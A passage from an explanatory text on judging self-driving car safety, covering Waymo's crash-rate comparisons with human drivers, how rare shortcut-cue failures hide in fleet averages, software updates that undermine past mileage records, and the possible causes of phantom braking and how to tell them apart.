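The human rate has to come from similar driving, because crash rates vary by city and type of road. In its 2024 account of the towed pickup, Waymo mentions earlier research that compared its police-reported and injury-causing crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Serious crashes are easier to compare than minor ones, because human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. Even if the latest comparison used a human rate twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 90%.

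Cummings wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Both figures could be right, because she was writing about older cars from several companies and few rear-end collisions are serious.

A reduction of 95% is strong evidence that what Waymo's system has learned, together with its designed rules, works well where the cars drive. It does not show whether the system represents object categories, because a reliable proxy can lead to equally safe driving. In the invented first city, a fleet that slowed behind cars with dark curves in their mirrors would also have a good safety record. It might keep that record in the sunny city, where slowing behind careful drivers would be unnecessary but seldom dangerous.

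A rare failure can also disappear in the average. Suppose a cue misleads the car on a fraction f of its miles and makes a serious crash k times as likely there. The overall crash rate is then multiplied by

1 + f × (k − 1)

If the cue misleads the car on one mile in a thousand and makes a crash ten times as likely on that mile, the overall crash rate rises by 0.9%. A fleet that had 5% of the human crash rate would then have 5.045% of it, and the company would still report a 95% reduction.

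The school-bus failures caused no collisions, so an analyst looking only at crashes would have missed them. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so it received roughly one such citation for every 1.2 million miles.

A fleet may also have driven its past miles with different software. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school-bus problem. Cruise noted that its collision with an articulated bus was the only one of its kind in more than a million driverless miles, but the faulty code had been in use for only ten weeks. Like a driving model retrained with a new random seed, an updated system can behave differently in situations where the old one was safe.

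The companies also choose where their cars drive, sometimes with a regulator's encouragement. Waymo has stopped using freeways, so its new miles will add no evidence about closed freeway lanes. A good record on city streets would not show how its cars handle those lanes, just as ALVINN's miles beside grass did not show how it would handle the bridge.

### Braking for no visible reason

Phantom braking is sudden, hard braking when a driver can see no reason for it. Cummings reports that it has affected both driver-assistance and self-driving cars from many manufacturers, and in 2023 she called the cause "still a mystery". By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Those complaints predate Tesla's move to end-to-end driving, so they are not evidence about its current driving models. They also don't measure how often phantom braking happens, since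 many drivers never complain and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

The difficulty is that very different faults produce the same braking. The table gives four possible causes and evidence that would favour each one.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The software classifies a shadow as an obstacle | The car's records show an object there, and the braking stops when the sun moves |
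| It recognises a car in the next lane and wrongly expects it to cut in | The records show the two paths crossing, and the braking stops when that car is absent |
| The map has the wrong speed limit | The planned speed drops at the same place in any traffic or weather |
| A model has learned to associate something in view with braking | The braking stops when an engineer edits that thing out of the video |

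The first fault is a mistake about category, and the second is a mistake about what to expect. The third involves no mistake about other road users. The fourth does not show whether the model has learned an object category or a pattern of pixels. More than one fault could contribute to the same stop.

A driver's complaint usually contains none of this evidence. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber supplied the system's classifications and predicted paths and a playback of the sensor data. A car running an end-to-end model might have recorded only the video, its own motion and the planned path. A driver can also misjudge the cause, like the operator in the CW-Net tests who blamed a traffic cone.

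If a car slowed sharply because the driver ahead was wearing a hat, the person inside would probably see an ordinary car ahead and report phantom braking. Few people would look for a hat in the other car's door mirror, so hundreds of complaints might never mention one. To find the connection, engineers would have to collect the videos, notice that hats were unusually common in them, compare them with videos in which the car followed hat-wearers without braking, and then edit the hats out to see whether the car still braked.
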